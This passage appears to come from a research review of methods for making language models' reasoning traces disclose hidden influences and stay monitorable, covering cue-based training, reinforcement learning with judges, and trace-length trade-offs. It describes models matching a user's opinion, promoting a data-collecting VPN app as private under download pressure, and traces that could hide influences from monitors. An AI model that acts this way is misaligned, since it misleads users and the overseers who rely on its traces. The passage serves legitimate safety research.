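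In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to disclose hidden influences on its answers. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one answer. A second model reads the first model's trace and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to say that the cue influenced it, and they then train it on the new version.

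In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS 120B noted this opinion in its trace, then argued that the offense was minor. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It gave the same answer both times, but the second trace shows that it did so to match the user's opinion.

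On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87% of influenced answers after the training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. A small version takes about two and a half hours and costs $6.25.

The improvement was much smaller for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. On a 100-point score that combines detection and false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favor of an answer but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Predictions improved by about two points, and on some tasks this was because the model's answers had become more consistent rather than because its traces were more informative.

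Fu and colleagues trained models on a wider range of influences, including useful evidence, suggested answers, and pressure to underperform or deceive. They first point out that detection is hard to measure because researchers can't tell which answers depended on an influence. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 80 times in 100 with a hint and 40 times in 100 without it. About 40 of the 80 answers then depended on the hint. If a monitor flags 48 of the 80, it may have caught all 40 that depended on the hint, or only 8. Fu and colleagues therefore report both a best-case and a worst-case score.

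They tested three ways of training. The first two use a copy of the model that receives private instructions to explain what part the influence played. The model learns from the copy's traces in one, and from the copy's token-by-token ratings of the model's own traces in the other. The third is reinforcement learning with two judges. One checks whether the answer shows the influence, and the other checks whether the trace gives the influence as a reason. The model gets 4 points if both judges find this, loses 2 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does.

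The tests used three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and three monitors. The best-case score rose in all 27 combinations, by 0.01 to 30.5 points out of 100, and the worst-case score rose in 26. Fu and colleagues didn't test models instructed to hide their reasoning, and they don't claim that higher scores prove greater faithfulness.

Both methods use another model's reading of the trace as a training signal, a practice Baker and colleagues warned about. The methods reduce the danger by rewarding a match between trace and behavior instead of penalizing the behavior. A model that follows a hint therefore gets more reward for disclosing this in its trace than for hiding it.

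Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning does not reward a model for behaving better. A model that deceives a user and discloses this in its trace earns 4 points, while a model that stays honest earns none. One test prompt is about how to advertise a VPN app that supposedly protects privacy but collects users' data. The original Qwen3.5-9B rejected the deception in its trace but still promoted the app's privacy. The trained versions also promoted privacy, but their traces linked this to the pressure for downloads. A monitor would learn more from those traces, but the app's customers would be no better off. Developers would need a separate reward for good conduct, which should depend on the model's actions rather than on what it discloses in its trace.

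### Answering first and saying so

A simpler option is to let a model answer immediately when it can, state in its output that it did so, and then give reasons that support the answer. Readers would know not to treat those reasons as a record of how the model found the answer, and the model wouldn't have to write a made-up search for an answer it already had.

Traces could be much shorter. Scalena and colleagues cut their length by up to 55%, with a negligible effect on performance, by stopping them where the model settled on its answer. Yu and colleagues went further and trained their model to answer directly, without a trace. Its performance did not drop on tasks where its traces had not contributed to its answers.

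On the tasks where traces mattered, though, answering immediately lowered scores by 18 points. Developers could allow immediate answers only for kinds of question where they have measured little or no drop, but a question of a familiar kind can still be unusual. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would probably have gotten the Python question wrong if it had answered immediately.

Shorter traces can also give monitors less information. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training GPT-OSS 120B to be brief lowered its traces' average rating for completeness and clarity from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Hase and Potts found that telling the same model to reason for longer hardly helped a monitor detect the influence of cues.

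The model's statement that it answered at once would have to be true, but developers can check that statement more easily than they can check the model's reasons. If they made the model answer before it began its trace, they would see whether it already had an answer. They could also reward accurate statements about when it reached its answer without penalizing anything else in the trace.

None of these experiments tested the whole arrangement. Yu and colleagues' model answered directly but didn't explain its answers or say how it had reached them, and Scalena and colleagues cut the traces short from outside. Their results give some idea of how much accuracy models lose by answering at once. To find out whether it helps for a model to say how it reached its answer, researchers would have to give readers the same answers and reasons with and without that statement, and compare how many wrong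 answers the readers catch.
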